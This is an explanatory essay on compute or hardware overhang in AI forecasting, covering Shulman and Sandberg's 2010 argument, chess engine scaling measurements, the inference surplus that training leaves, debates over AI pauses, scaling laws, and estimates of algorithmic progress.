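Shulman and Sandberg based an argument on the idea in 2010. Salamon repeated its main point the following year, writing that if software is the bottleneck, the hardware may be able to run AIs at far more than human speed by the time somebody has designed them. In 2012 she and Muehlhauser called this "computing overhang". *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) explains the term with a story in which Moore's law continues but the algorithms for general intelligence prove "fiendishly difficult". When the software comes, cheap computers are everywhere, and copies of the AI soon outnumber people.

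Bostrom also used the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), in the chapter on how quickly an AI might go from human level to far beyond it. He defined the rate of improvement as optimisation power (the skilled effort going into the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). A hardware overhang lowers recalcitrance, because adding machines is easier than finding ideas. So does a "content overhang", the stock of human writing that a new AI could read. Bostrom thought a fast or medium-paced transition likely. A contributor to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, found the case weak. The contributor wrote that both overhangs had probably been used up already, and that each could happen only once anyway.

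AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, gives the most careful short definition in *Hardware overhang* (2018). There is an overhang if, when the software for powerful AI systems appears, enough hardware already exists to run many of them, so that one such system probably means a large number. Without an overhang, the software appears while the hardware is still expensive, and powerful AIs stay rare for a while.

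### The argument of 2010

Shulman and Sandberg assumed that an AI's effective intelligence is proportional to the hardware it gets. More hardware may make it faster or more capable, or allow more copies to work at once. They concluded that the amount of hardware available when the first human-level AI was built would depend on what had delayed its development.

If hardware is the constraint, somebody will build AGI almost as soon as anyone can afford a big enough machine. Sandberg pictured a future equivalent of Sequoia, a supercomputer IBM was building at the time, or of Google's servers. The first AGI would take up nearly all of this hardware. Its builders could not run a second copy until they got more, so growth would start at about the pace of Moore's law.

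Now suppose that insight was the constraint, and computers passed the level AGI needs years ago and kept improving. If the software arrives 15 years after hardware parity, and computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, ten doublings mean that the money that would have bought a machine running one copy at parity now buys one that runs 2^10, or 1,024. Builders in the hardware-limited case also reach that number, but over 15 years, while everybody can watch. A delay of 5 years gives 10 copies, and a delay of 30 years gives about a million.

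Shulman and Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gradual transition, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg wrote that it looks "hard to coherently argue for a late but smooth singularity." This makes AI's slow progress less reassuring. Sandberg feared that after a long run of disappointments most societies would be unprepared for a breakthrough. He thought there would be little time to make the AIs docile, and that the large advantage of moving first would tempt people to neglect safety.

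He could not find a good remedy. One option was to look for the missing ideas sooner, but he presumed somebody would already have found them if this were easy. Another was to speed up brain emulation, which depends more on hardware. But emulation can have its own overhang if neuroscientists take too long to learn what it has to include. He also considered deliberately slowing Moore's law, but questioned who would want to.

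### Whether late has to mean sudden

The conclusion depends on an assumption about how the ideas arrive. If C rises smoothly and R falls smoothly, they are equal when AGI first becomes possible, and the first AGI uses the whole machine no matter how late it comes.

Suppose that when computers match the brain, the best known methods need a million times as much compute as the brain. Hardware then doubles in power every 18 months, and researchers halve the compute requirement every three years. The gap halves every year, so it closes after about 20 years. By then the builders' machine is about 10,000 times as powerful as a brain, but their AGI needs all of that power, so the transition comes late and without an overhang. Afterwards the number of copies they can run doubles every year, which is faster than Moore's law alone would allow but much less sudden than getting a thousand copies at once.

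The kind of overhang that worried Shulman and Sandberg therefore requires R to fall suddenly, from above what the builders can afford to far below it. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether design progress comes in such lumps. Shulman and Sandberg's view that important inventions are rare gave them a reason to expect lumps, but that view is a guess about how research works, and without it the late and smooth transition is coherent.

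Their explanation for the delay also makes it less clear what the extra copies would achieve. If AI research is slow because its steps have to follow one another, 1,024 artificial researchers will run into the same limit as human ones. One researcher running 1,024 times as fast would do better, since it could do nearly three years of thinking in a day, though it would still have to wait for its experiments. Yudkowsky had made a related point in *Hard takeoff*, where he wrote that four chimpanzees do not add up to a human, and that a thousand scientists who talk to one another are not like one scientist who has read and remembered everything. The surplus hardware would help most if the software could use it to produce a faster or better mind, and we can't determine that from hardware figures alone.

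### Measuring an overhang in chess

Chess programs offer a way to test the idea, because anyone can run a modern program at the speed of an old computer. Hippke used this method in *Measuring hardware overhang* and found that Stockfish on a 1994 computer would match Deep Blue. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke (2021) repeated the work with a better method and revised the computer's date to 1997.

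He began with Stockfish 8 examining about 17.5 million positions before each move, which gives it a rating of 3302. He had it play against a copy with half the thinking time, measured how many rating points the copy lost, and halved the time again. He did this twelve times. Each row here has a sixteenth of the compute of the row above:

| Positions examined per move | Rating | Loss from the row above |
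|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 97 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 403 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 899 |

Hippke then used speed tests of old computers to work out when a home machine could first have examined that many positions. Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on the home computers of 1997, but the programs people actually had didn't reach it on home computers until about 2006. He put the overhang at about ten years at most.

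He based his earlier date on processor speeds in MIPS and his later one on the speed of the chess program itself. The match between speeds and years could still be off by a factor of a few. He also ran Stockfish largely unmodified. Rewriting it for the old machines could probably have made it a few times faster, which would make the overhang larger.

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed taking Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer championship, and a modern champion, and running each on the other's hardware. Hippke ran a version of this experiment with Fritz and Stockfish 8. With modern software, a team could have won in 1995 while spending about 50 times less on compute than the winner did. With modern hardware and the old software, the reduction would have been far more than 1,000-fold.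 By this measure, hardware contributed much more than software.

The answer reverses if the target is the standard of play in 2015. Modern software reaches that standard on a 2015 computer, but the 1995 program basically cannot be scaled up that far, because each doubling of its compute brings a smaller gain than the last. Software now looks far more important than hardware. Fritz's programmers had chosen methods that worked well on the machines of 1995. Much of what later programmers achieved was to find methods that keep improving with thousands of times more compute, and those methods have little advantage on a slow machine.

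The amount of hardware that better ideas can replace is therefore not fixed, even for one game. The same advance in K cuts R about fiftyfold for one level of play and by some enormous factor for another. Nobody has reached AGI, so it resembles the 2015 target as seen from 1995. A forecaster who measures how far better methods have reduced the hardware needed for what AI can already do may badly underestimate how much those methods contribute to reaching AGI.

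Chess also shows that a large overhang can exist without causing a sudden jump. The home computers of 1997 were fast enough, but programmers found Stockfish's improvements one at a time over two decades, and the best programs got better gradually. The overhang would have caused a jump only if somebody had found all the improvements at once. Even then, extra hardware would have added little to a program that was already strong. At the top of Hippke's table, sixteen times as much compute adds 97 points.

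### The surplus that training leaves

In Shulman and Sandberg's hardware-limited scenario, builders can barely afford to run their AGI. For modern builders, training is the larger expense. If they can barely afford to train an AGI, they will have far more hardware than they need to run it, even if software never lagged behind hardware.

The size of the surplus follows from two standard approximations. Let N be the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Let D be the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data.

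- To produce one token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. That is 2N FLOP.
- To train on one token, it does the same 2N and then about 4N more, working backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change. That is 6N FLOP, so the whole training run takes 6ND.

Training on a token therefore takes three times as much computation as producing one. A cluster of computers that trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, processes about 1.93 million tokens a second. If it stops training and runs the model instead, it can produce three times as many, about 5.79 million a second. This is enough to run roughly 580,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each.

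In general, the number of copies is 3D/(Tr), where T is the length of the training run in seconds and r is the number of tokens each copy produces per second. N cancels, so the number of copies doesn't depend on the model's size.

This calculation assumes that the cluster works as efficiently when it runs the model as when it trains it, but producing text one token at a time often leaves processors waiting for data from memory. It also leaves out the compute each copy uses to read tokens, and the compute and memory each copy needs to look back over earlier text, which grow as the text gets longer. These omissions make the estimated number of copies too high. Counting only a single training run could make it too low, because a developer's failed runs and experiments may need more hardware than that run did.

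The biggest simplification is treating a copy that runs at 10 tokens a second as one worker. That is seven or eight words a second, which is faster than people talk, but a model may have to write out a lot of reasoning before it answers. If it needs 100,000 tokens to solve a problem that takes a person a minute, it has to produce 1,667 tokens a second to keep up. The cluster could then support about 3,500 workers instead of 580,000.

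Even 3,500 copies is more than the 1,024 that Shulman and Sandberg's argument gives after a 15-year delay. So their reassuring case, in which hardware is the constraint and the first AGI has no spare hardware to run copies on, doesn't hold for a system that takes far more computing power to train than to run. Moravec had part of this idea in 1998, when he described a factory that copies one robot's training into many.

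The two surpluses differ in how much warning they give. An overhang from a late insight is by nature a surprise, while developers can calculate the surplus from training before the run begins and plan for it. How hundreds of thousands of copies would affect the pace of further progress is a separate question. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that if AIs take over AI research, the feedback could outweigh diminishing returns and speed up progress considerably.

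### A word with too many meanings

By the spring of 2023, people were using "overhang" so loosely that *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a LessWrong post, advised them to drop the term or define it every time. The author had asked friends what it meant and got different answers, most commonly that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author thought this definition was useless because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods. It means something only for a given level of knowledge, which it doesn't specify (in the notation used here, it mentions C but leaves out K).

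The definitions in circulation compare different things:

| Source | What there is a surplus of | What it exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Hardware that people could switch to running AI | What one powerful AI needs to run |
| Muehlhauser and Bostrom | Cheap computing power built up while the software was late | What a human-level AI needs to run |
| LessWrong's reference page | What new algorithms can get out of existing computers | What the old algorithms got out of them |
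| *Taboo "compute overhang"* | Compute that developers could quickly put into a training run | The largest training run so far |

The reference page's definition of hardware overhang does not require AGI. Its example is a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, according to a 2010 report by the American president's science advisers. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000. If hardware speed doubled every 18 months, matching the algorithms' contribution would have taken another 23 years of hardware progress. This is a striking example of better algorithms substituting for faster hardware, but it did not result in a thousand copies of a program running at once.

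The last definition in the table is about training before AGI exists. One reply to the post suggested keeping the word but splitting it into two terms. A "pre-AGI" overhang would mean that somebody could find an AGI algorithm before developers have scaled training as far as they can. A "post-AGI" overhang would mean that the first AGI uses its compute badly, so it could soon become much more intelligent on the same machines. Another reply defended the meaning that the author had dismissed, arguing that it is worth knowing whether people are one or two easy insights away from building AGI with far less compute than they already use.

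The complaint is fair, because someone who believes in one of these surpluses can easily reject another. For example, a developer whose largest training run uses every chip it can get has no overhang by the post's definition, but it will be able to run a great many copies of whatever it trains.

### Whether a pause would build an overhang

The vagueness matters most in the argument that pausing AI development would be dangerous because it builds an overhang. Scott Alexander set out this argument in 2023 in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous. According to the argument, a six-month pause in training big models might slow algorithmic progress a little, since researchers would have fewer large models to test algorithms on, but it would not slow hardware progress at all. When the pause ended, companies would rush to use six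 months of hardware progress at once. This jump would be worse than gradual progress, which lets people find mistakes in relatively simple AIs first.

Here the overhang is the compute available beyond what developers are allowed to train with, and it can arise even if nobody was waiting for an idea. The jump when a pause ends is small if the pause is short. If the compute that a fixed sum buys doubles every 18 months, it grows by 26% in six months and about 100-fold in ten years. The argument is therefore much stronger against long pauses than against the six-month pause that an open letter asked for in 2023. Developers might also keep building data centres during a pause, and their total compute would then grow faster than prices alone suggest.

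Supporters of a pause can reply that it does not leave the world with more hardware than it would otherwise have had on the same date. At worst, AI catches up with where it would have been, and people have had the extra time. Alexander accepted that this time was a real benefit, since researchers could use it to learn how to control AIs. They would lose experience with the systems in between, but supporters can answer that a government able to enforce a ban can recover much of that experience by raising the limit on training compute in steps instead of all at once.

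Hardware may not keep growing at the same rate either, because companies build chips and data centres for customers who expect to use them. In September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown, the investment firm Invesco argued in *Are we slowing down AI progress?* that better models and wider adoption drive demand for compute, and that a real slowdown could threaten the improvement in models. But Invesco expected existing models to get cheaper and attract more users, so that demand would keep rising. If that is right, a pause would slow hardware growth somewhat without stopping it. Chips would be busy serving customers during the pause, but their owners could switch them to training once it ended.

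A more direct reply is to restrict the hardware as well. Sandberg had considered slowing Moore's law because he feared an overhang, in which hardware gets far ahead of AI. Opponents of a pause use the same fear as a reason to keep training.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had earlier linked shorter timelines to a smaller overhang, but by September 2026 he supported slowing down. So did Dario Amodei of Anthropic. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* quotes him as saying that even an extra year or two, if spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. At the usual doubling time, a fixed sum would buy between 1.6 and 2.5 times as much compute after a delay of that length.

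NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports only objections other than hardware overhang. Smaller companies feared that a freeze would lock in the leaders' advantage, four customers had sued over an alleged agreement to slow down, and President Trump warned that China would benefit. This is one news report, and others may well have raised the overhang in the same debate. The overhang objection certainly applies to some of the proposals more than to others.

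ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares two ways for American companies to slow down. In one, the government limits their compute or their use of AI to automate research. Unused hardware could then pile up, as Alexander described. But the article also points out that each step up in ability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last, so a company that gives up much of its compute loses less ground than one might expect. Doubling compute does not double what the AI can do, so the jump when the restrictions end is also limited.

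Under the other, companies keep training but hold new models back longer for testing. This builds no surplus of training compute, since training never stops. The public would still see larger jumps between releases if companies skipped releasing some models, but the developers would have worked with every model in between.

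## How much of deep learning's progress came from compute

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers by adjusting the strengths of their connections a little after each batch of examples. It is the closest thing the old dispute over hardware and insight has had to an experiment. From 2012 onwards, AI researchers kept using this family of methods while increasing the compute they used by a factor of many thousands, and the results kept improving. But they also kept changing the methods, so there is no control group to separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods.

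### From image recognition to the Bitter Lesson

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a network, later called AlexNet, in a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. With five guesses per photograph, AlexNet missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. They trained AlexNet on 1.2 million labelled photographs using backpropagation, a method well known since the 1980s. Training took less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games.

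AlexNet had about 650,000 neurons. Bostrom had written in 1998 that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand. Hinton later listed what had held neural networks back, and a blog post, *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017), quotes the list:

- Labelled datasets were thousands of times too small.
- Computers were millions of times too slow.
- Researchers set the connections' starting strengths "in a stupid way".
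- They used the wrong non-linearity, which is the rule that turns a neuron's total input into its output.

The last two are ideas. The post counts the better starting strengths as mild evidence for the insight-centric view, but the non-linearity as weak evidence for the other side. Theorists had believed that the non-linearity needed to be a smooth function, which delayed the discovery that a simple function with a sharp corner works better. It is still hard to explain why it does. People are likely to make that sort of discovery by trying things on fast computers.

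Better methods also help when the network doesn't grow. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network that read handwritten digits. When he used modern training techniques but kept the network the same size, its error rate fell by 60%.

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing 300,000-fold from AlexNet to the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero. Doubling every 18 months would have increased it about elevenfold over the same five years. Cheaper chips therefore explain little of the growth, which came mostly from developers using more chips for longer.

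The following year Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning from reward), argued in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation had beaten all others by a large margin. Researchers kept building their own understanding of chess, Go, speech or vision into their programs. This helped at first and satisfied the researchers, but then progress levelled off and others overtook them with methods that used more compute. He thought search and learning were the two methods that could scale without limit.

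Samuel Albanie, a computer vision researcher, described his own experience of this in an essay excerpted in *The compute theory of everything* (2026). He had spent months designing networks with knowledge of vision built into their structure. In early 2021 a simple system beat his approach because its makers had used far more compute to train it. He then found Moravec's 1976 essay and concluded that his new belief in the importance of compute was fifty years old. The blogger who reproduced the passage replied that compute is necessary but not sufficient.

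Sutton's lesson is weaker than people sometimes claim. It supports Moravec over anyone who hoped to program knowledge in by hand. But search and learning are ideas too, and most ways of doing them don't scale, so someone who follows Sutton's advice still has to find the ones that do.

### Scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how one good method improves with scale. They trained many networks to predict the next token in a text and found that a simple formula describes the results:

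L(C) = (C₀/C)^α, with α ≈ 0.050 and C₀ ≈ 3.1 × 10^8 petaflop-days

L is the loss, which measures how badly the network predicts text it has not seen. If the network gives the correct token a probability p, the loss on that token is −ln p, and L is the average over all tokens in that text. C is the training compute, assuming that developers choose the best network size for it. A petaflop-day is 10^15 FLOP a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. C₀ is a constant that depends on how the text is divided into tokens, and α determines how quickly the loss falls as compute increases.

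| Training compute (petaflop-days) | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.35 | 3.5% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 9.4% |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 19% |

Each step multiplies compute by a thousand and the loss by 0.71. The returns are steady in proportion but diminishing in absolute terms, since the first step lowers the loss by 0.98 and the second by only 0.69. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05), or 2^20, times as much compute. This factor of about a million is the same as Moravec's gap between a PDP-10 and a brain.

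The last row is an extrapolation. The largest networks Kaplan and his colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters and needed about 14 petaflop-days of compute at the usual training length. They expected the trend to flatten before the loss reached zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

A scaling law describes how much the loss falls as C grows while K stays fixed. It does not give R, because nobody knows what loss an AGI would have, or whether loss on text is the right thing to measure. It did give developers a reason to spend money on larger training runs, because they could estimate beforehand how much the loss would fall. There was no such estimate for Moravec's hypothetical supercomputer.

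Kaplan and colleagues also found that the network's shape hardly mattered. Changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected the loss. But they advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger networks and little of it for more text, which turned out to be a serious mistake. For a millionfold increase in compute, their formulas give about 24,000 times as many parameters and 42 times as much data.

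Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that both should grow equally, by a thousand times each in this example. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks. Their scaling law has separate terms for the two quantities:

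L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model could avoid, A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite network, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having finite data. All the constants come from fitting the formula to training runs. If a developer enlarges only the network, only A/N^α shrinks, and B/D^β eventually becomes the larger of the two.

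According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Kaplan's group went wrong by extrapolating from the early part of training runs, which favoured large networks trained briefly. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) found faults in one of the three methods Hoffmann's group used, although the corrected version agrees with the other two. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that Hoffmann's formula predicts the loss of larger models badly, and does worse the further it extrapolates.

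Chinchilla beat Gopher because of a better idea, with no extra compute. But Hoffmann and his colleagues found that idea by training hundreds of models and studying the results, which is how Moravec had expected researchers to find ideas.

### How fast the methods improved

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. A new method that matches an old one with half the compute is twice as efficient. Gains in efficiency measure how far R falls as K rises, for some level of ability well short of AGI. In image recognition, a 2020 estimate put the compute needed to match AlexNet at 44 times less than was originally used, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year over seven years.

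Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected results from about 230 language models released between 2012 and 2023 for *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They fitted a version of Hoffmann's formula in which each year of progress has the same effect as increasing parameters and data by a fixed percentage. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a roughly threefold reduction each year. Between 2014 and 2023 it fell about 22,000-fold, while physical compute grew about a millionfold.

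They also estimated how much of the progress came from compute and how much from better algorithms. They added the improvements one at a time, calculated how much each reduced the prediction error, and averaged the results over all possible orders. Compute, in the form of larger networks and more data, accounted for 60% to 95% of the reduction, and better algorithms for 5% to 40%. The algorithms' share was about 41% between a network from 2012 and one from 2016, but only 7% between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3.

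Other estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into a single scale of ability. They used the Llama models, which Meta had trained in several sizes by the same recipe, to estimate how much extra compute improves ability. They attributed any further improvement in the leading models to better methods. They estimated that methods improved about sixfold a year, but the figure ranged from no gain to fiftyfold depending on which Llama family they used.

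In December 2025, Aaron Scher of the MIRI Technical Governance Team, part of the institute Yudkowsky founded, measured catch-up progress, or how quickly the compute needed to match an ability falls once somebody has reached it. The team's estimates ranged from 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports his overall guess as 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

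Such estimates can give very strange results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold gain in efficiency in a month, which would compound to 244 million-fold in a year. Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI post, reviewed the evidence, called it "pretty shoddy" and settled on a guess of tenfold, with a range of 2 to 50.

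A more recent experiment gives a much lower number. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them. Together, the recipes and datasets improved 1.57-fold a year.

| Estimate | Gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | Predicting text, before any later training |
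| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 (1 to 50) | Ability of the leading models |
| MIRI Technical Governance Team | 16 to 60 | Matching an ability somebody has already reached |
| Ho's guess for Epoch AI | 10 (2 to 50) | All training, including later stages |
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | Small models on fairly easy tests |

Estimates of algorithmic progress may agree only by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three that all come to three- or fourfold a year, but argues that they measure different things. One is about the cost of running models, and the other two are about training.

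Growth in training compute is easier to measure than improvement in methods. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, an online dashboard, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. If methods improve k-fold a year, the combined gain is 5k-fold a year, and the methods' share on a logarithmic scale is ln(k) / ln(5k). That share is 22% for k = 1.57, 41% for 3, 53% for 6 and 63% for 16. The rate of improvement in methods is uncertain enough that either compute or methods could have contributed more.

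The fivefold growth also includes increased spending, whereas Moravec and Bostrom extrapolated the computing power that a fixed sum buys. Epoch AI finds that this has risen by 49% a year for AI chips since 2023, doubling every 20 months. Training costs have meanwhile risen 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives 5.2-fold annual growth, and spending accounts for about three quarters of it on a logarithmic scale. Moravec's 1976 forecast failed because nobody would pay for a million processors. After 2012, developers bought more chips because they had programs that improved predictably with more of them.

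### Gains that appear only at large scale

Ho doubted some of his own numbers. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier, yet the two designs are not very different.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the missing gains by experiment. They undid a small modern transformer's improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, and including the transformer design itself, they reduced it 7.9-fold compared with an LSTM, the older kind of network that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Even after adding published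 estimates for changes they hadn't tested, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, compared with the 2024 estimate of 22,000-fold.

They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew as the performance target got harder, from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. This means the transformer has a larger exponent in its scaling law, so no fixed number can describe its advantage, which grows with compute.

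When Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 2023 levels of compute, the total gain over an LSTM was 3,360-fold. Switching from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and switching from Kaplan's advice to Hoffmann's contributed another factor of 3.7. These are the two changes whose value depends on scale, and together they account for 88% of the total gain in log terms. All the other changes combined contributed a factor of about 2.6.

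The LSTMs were trained with less than 10^17 FLOP, so conclusions about 10^22 require extrapolating over more than five orders of magnitude. Over that range, a small error in an exponent makes a large difference. The Epoch AI post quotes a total of more than 20,000-fold at 10^23, apparently from an earlier version of the paper. People have also spent far less effort tuning LSTMs at large scale than transformers. But the widening gap itself was measured, and that alone makes it hard to divide the credit between hardware and insight.

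Suppose, for example, that a new method with C units of compute does as well as an old one with C^1.2. A laboratory starts with the old method and 10^5 units, and ends with the new method and 10^15. We can measure its progress by how much compute the old method would have needed for the same results. That amount rises from 10^5 to 10^18 units, a factor of 10^13.

- If the idea comes first, it is worth a factor of 10, and the hardware is then worth 10^12.
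- If the hardware comes first, it is worth 10^10, and the idea is then worth a factor of 1,000.

The idea and the hardware are the same in both cases. The hundredfold difference comes from combining them, and neither would have produced it alone. One way to divide the credit is to average over the possible orders of adding them, as Ho and colleagues did in 2024, but this is a convention, since measurement can't separate the two contributions.

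The measured rate of progress in methods also depends on what they are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same more efficient design, in which only part of the network works on each token. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but they are always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers of the same date, so by that comparison there is no growth. The methods don't change during the series, so the exponential improvement over LSTMs comes from making the models larger.

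Training data doesn't fit neatly under hardware or insight either. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, contrasts Llama 2, which learned mostly from ordinary web pages, with Qwen3, whose developers trained it on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics and code to improve its test scores. In Patel and Han's experiment, six years of improvements in data produced a 12-fold gain, compared with 3.7-fold from six years of improvements in model recipes. They warn, however, that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have spare capacity to absorb bad text.

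Choosing data well is a kind of insight, but it isn't the theory of intelligence that McCarthy was waiting for. Some of the gains from better data also depend on compute used to train other models. In distillation, for example, a small model learns from the output of a larger one. The Epoch AI post cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the compute. Counting only the small model's training gives a thirtyfold gain in efficiency, but it leaves out the compute used to train the large model.

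K also depends on C in another way. Researchers often can't tell whether an idea is good until they have tried it at scale. Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many changes look good in small models but stop helping in large ones. Other changes may look bad in small models but help in large ones, and a laboratory with small computers would discard them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models progress in algorithms as a result of the compute that researchers spend on experiments, with no separate role for the number of researchers. The paper defends this mainly as a plausible simplification. On that assumption, the growth of C drives both sides of the inequality.

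### The transformer and AlphaGo Zero

In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, a new idea about how to use existing hardware. An LSTM has to finish processing one token before it starts the next, but a transformer can process all the tokens of a training passage at the same time, which suits chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel.

Estimates of how much compute the transformer saved differ widely. Ho and colleagues estimated a 6.6-fold saving at 10^22 FLOP, assuming that all the designs scale alike. Gundlach and colleagues dropped that assumption and estimated a 352-fold saving at about the same scale. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as it has for notable models, developers using LSTMs would have reached the same loss a little over one year later on the first estimate and about four years later on the second. If they had a fixed budget and the compute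 it could buy doubled every 18 months, the delays would be about four years and about thirteen years.

Both figures count only FLOPs, so they leave out the benefit of working in parallel. Patel and Han think this sort of benefit was the main contribution of research on models. As networks and computer clusters grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out or chips sit idle until data arrives. Much of the research removed these obstacles so that developers could use more compute. In the inequality, such ideas raise the C that developers can use, so a measure that counts only reductions in R leaves them out.

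The transformer was the kind of insight McCarthy's side had in mind, but people without large computers would have had little reason to value it, because older designs can be more efficient at small scale.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, gave the two sides a single program to argue over. The first AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, but AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. At each turn, a network suggested good moves and estimated who was winning, and a search program used both to look ahead and find a better move. DeepMind then trained the network to predict what the search had chosen, which made the next search stronger. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It also ran on 4 of Google's AI chips, compared with 48 for the earlier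 version.

In a post that month, Yudkowsky took this as evidence that algorithms are important. The program was simpler and much stronger than its predecessor, ran on far fewer chips, and used no human knowledge of Go beyond the rules. *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* replied that the program looked like something people could have found by trial and error with the machine learning knowledge of 2015 and the hardware of 2020.

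DeepMind's own tests support Yudkowsky up to a point. Replacing the old network design with a residual network, which lets signals skip layers, added about 600 rating points, and merging two separate networks into one added about 600 more. A player 600 points ahead should win about 97% of the time. But residual networks came from image recognition and were public by the end of 2015, so this part of the design was within the knowledge the reply allows.

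The reply is impossible to test, but if it is right, DeepMind's insight made up for three years of hardware progress. DeepMind had the program in 2017, and the hardware that blind trial and error supposedly needed came in 2020. Three years is a fourfold increase in compute at the usual rate of one doubling every 18 months, and about a 70-fold increase at the rate at which notable training runs grew.

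Yudkowsky's reading has a larger gap, because the small number of chips covers only the compute for playing, not for training. Training AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet, which put it at the top of OpenAI's chart. DeepMind's idea was to use compute to generate training examples without any human games, and it would have been useless to anyone without enough compute to play millions of games. The method also works best where a program can check the result of every game perfectly, as in Go, so it is limited evidence about general intelligence for either side.

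### What the early writers got right and wrong

Moravec was right that programs that learn would take over from hand-written ones, and that researchers with large computers would find ideas they would otherwise have missed. But in 1976 he wrongly thought, as McCarthy's 44-hour calculation had suggested, that the brute-force methods were already known. The researchers who built AlexNet did not know which operations to apply to a picture. The network learned them from examples, including edge detectors much like those Moravec had assumed.

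Training a network to recognize images takes far more compute than running it. AlexNet needs about 1.4 × 10^9 FLOP to classify a photograph. Training takes three times as much per photograph, and it went through 1.2 million photographs about 90 times, for a total of about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. At a generous estimate of a million FLOP a second, a PDP-10 could have classified one photograph in 23 minutes, if it fetched the network from disks. Training the network would have taken it about 15,000 years, or about 340 with the methods of 2019, which were 44 times more efficient.

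McCarthy's claim that existing computers were enough looks fairly reasonable for running such a program, but hopeless for producing one by any method we know. He could answer that the right theory would have made training unnecessary, and nothing in deep learning rules this out. But the improvements researchers have found amount to less than a hundredfold gain on small machines, and he needed ideas to provide more than a billionfold. His doubt that the ideas of 1976 were adequate holds up better, since the field did need new ones, and some of them helped as much as years of hardware progress.

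Moravec's opposing forecast has the same weakness, because it left out training. Training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that was not an AGI, on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. A computer running at Moravec's 10^14 operations a second would need about 186 years to do that.

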